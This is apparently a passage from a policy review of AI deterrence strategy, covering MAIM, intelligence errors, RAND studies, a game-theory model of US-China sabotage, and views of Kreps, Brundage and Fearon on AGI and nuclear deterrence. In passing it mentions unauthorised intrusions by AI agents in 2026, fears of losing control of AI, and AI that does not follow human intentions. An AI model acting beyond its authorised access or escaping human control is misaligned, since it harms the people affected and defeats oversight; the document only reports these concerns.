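Under assured destruction, nuclear states threatened to retaliate for an attack that nobody could fail to notice. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack a research project because of what it might soon produce. The chief objections are that intelligence about such projects may be too unreliable, that nobody has defined which project would justify an attack, and that the threat may not be believable.

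The missile gap, when US estimates overstated the number of Soviet missiles, gives good reason to doubt intelligence about rivals' AI programmes. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian body behind the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, may be the closest precedent, because an AI project could also have an innocent commercial purpose.

Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that analysts classify any project correctly 90 percent of the time. They will flag 9 of the 10, but also 19 of the 190 harmless projects. About two-thirds of the projects they flag will be harmless.

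*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, addresses whether a country would notice a rival's progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI) in time to respond. China would probably have time if AI took months or years to improve from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but a sudden breakthrough could catch it unawares. It is also easier for a country to notice a rival's rapid progress than to judge its purpose.

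The Soviet Union hinted at a threat of this kind to China in 1969, but China kept its weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre today would be much riskier, since both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, but it may not deter well, because a state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will repair the fault and carry on. The political scientist James Fearon observes in Kreps and colleagues that a military whose systems fail may not know whether an enemy or its own error is responsible.

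Nuclear deterrence also operated for years on bad intelligence, as supporters of MAIM can fairly point out. But in the 1950s that mostly led the United States to buy too many missiles, while under MAIM it could lead directly to an attack.

### RAND's plans

RAND researchers have proposed several alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

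*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases a whole strategy on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, much as Wohlstetter wanted Soviet planners to have less to gain from attacking bomber bases. This strategy seems safer than MAIM because it depends less on knowing exactly what the other side has achieved.

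There is less historical support for the assumption that a government will pay for protection before anything has gone wrong. Strategic Air Command was slow to protect its bombers despite RAND's warnings, even though the Air Force owned both the bombers and the bases. Private companies own most of the AI industry, and they have little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits the country. Mueller himself, writing in Kreps and colleagues, noted that defenders pay most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can then target whatever they have left weak.

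Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to examine why the United States and China might sabotage each other. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma. With invented payoffs, suppose each country gains 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. Whatever the other country does, each gains more by sabotaging, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the prospect of sabotage will keep the peace, but in this model both countries carry out sabotage and are worse off than if they had cooperated.

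Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each worsens the rivalry. The result for repeated rounds is unexpected because players in many such games cooperate for fear of later punishment. Cooperation becomes possible in his model when he includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not follow human intentions.

In the same invented example, if any sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by a further 2, a lone saboteur gains only 2, less than the 3 each gets when both cooperate. But a country that expects the other to sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, because it loses 1 instead of 2. Each country would therefore have to trust the other to cooperate.

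Root treats each country as a single player, a useful but historically doubtful simplification. McNamara and the Air Force wanted different things from the same nuclear policy, and AI companies have interests of their own. The superpowers also agreed on a hotline and a test ban while still competing, so a model in which rivalry usually prevents cooperation may underestimate the chances of small agreements.

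*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) argues that American officials were still paying too little attention to a comprehensive strategy, even after the AI Action Plan. It surveys existing AI strategy documents, sets out six archetypal strategies to help officials develop a comprehensive one, and recommends "no-regret" steps they could start with. Comparing whole strategies this way resembles Eisenhower's Solarium exercise and has the same weakness, because officials may overlook an option that nobody was asked to defend.

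It is also doubtful that a government can settle on one comprehensive strategy, given how much McNamara's speeches differed from his war plans. The no-regret steps have a better precedent in the Gaither panel's advice on protecting bombers, which did not depend on the panel's mistaken estimate of Soviet missiles.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants must advise the president after intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Such an exercise can reveal what officials would need to know and which options they lack, but real officials may never receive such a clear report.

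### Uncertainty, speed and nuclear deterrence

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Each assumes the worst and builds more, which alarms the others. She would rather shorten this period by developing AGI quickly, and openly enough for governments to follow one another's progress through published tests and the scale of computing. She also thinks AGI could help leaders avoid miscalculation, for example by predicting how an opponent would interpret a blockade.

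The main difficulty with her argument is that speed does not produce openness. She concedes that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. She also attributes the superpower crises of 1945 to 1962 to deep uncertainty, but the worst of them came a year after American officials had learned that the missile gap was false. They knew more about Soviet forces but still did not know what Khrushchev intended. The exposure of his weakness may even have given him a reason to put missiles in Cuba.

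Kreps wants armed forces to plan openly for AGI. Although she does not say so, it is reasonable to infer that governments should first agree on which signs of progress to share, because plans based on guesses about a rival could repeat the mistake of the missile gap.

Brundage considers speed itself the danger, because companies and governments that are racing will cut corners. He reports that outside testers used to get months with some new models before release but by 2025 typically got days or weeks. He acknowledges that better testing procedures may explain part of this, but doubts they explain all of it. He fears that automated weapons could escalate a fight before anyone understood it, that one state might attack another to stop its AI programme, that terrorists could misuse AI, and that people could lose control of it. The unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026 were much milder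 than these disasters, but they make the fear of losing control harder to dismiss.

Brundage is the most explicit about planning before events. He points out that the superpowers set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he wants common safety standards, inspections and penalties in place before a comparable crisis over AI. That would be difficult on his own timeline. Governments took nine years to get from Nehru's call for a halt to nuclear tests to a partial ban, and Brundage expected AI to be able to do most computer-based work in little more than two. If he is right about the pace, only simple measures such as incident channels are likely to be ready in time, though Brundage himself thinks a concerted effort could greatly speed up the rest.

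Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear deterrence. The country would need to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or block almost every one launched. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one survived. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and that the defender could use decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or deliver bombs by submarine or smuggler. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade despite its tiny economy, and he expects this to remain true even if its enemies have AGI.

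If Fearon is right, coming second in the race would not mean defeat, and both MAIM and a desperate sprint would lose much of their purpose. Governments would have more time to plan than Brundage fears, at least for a conflict between nuclear powers. This too is an inference, but Fearon says that the risk of a rival getting AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread propaganda. Threats to retaliate would do little against a group that nobody could identify, so planning for this danger would have to rely more on preventing access and preparing vaccines.

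Fearon's argument is strongest for the defense of a nuclear power's own territory. But American nuclear strategy was largely an attempt to protect allies, and Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief that AGI will let a rival disarm them. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more to stability than its actual capabilities.
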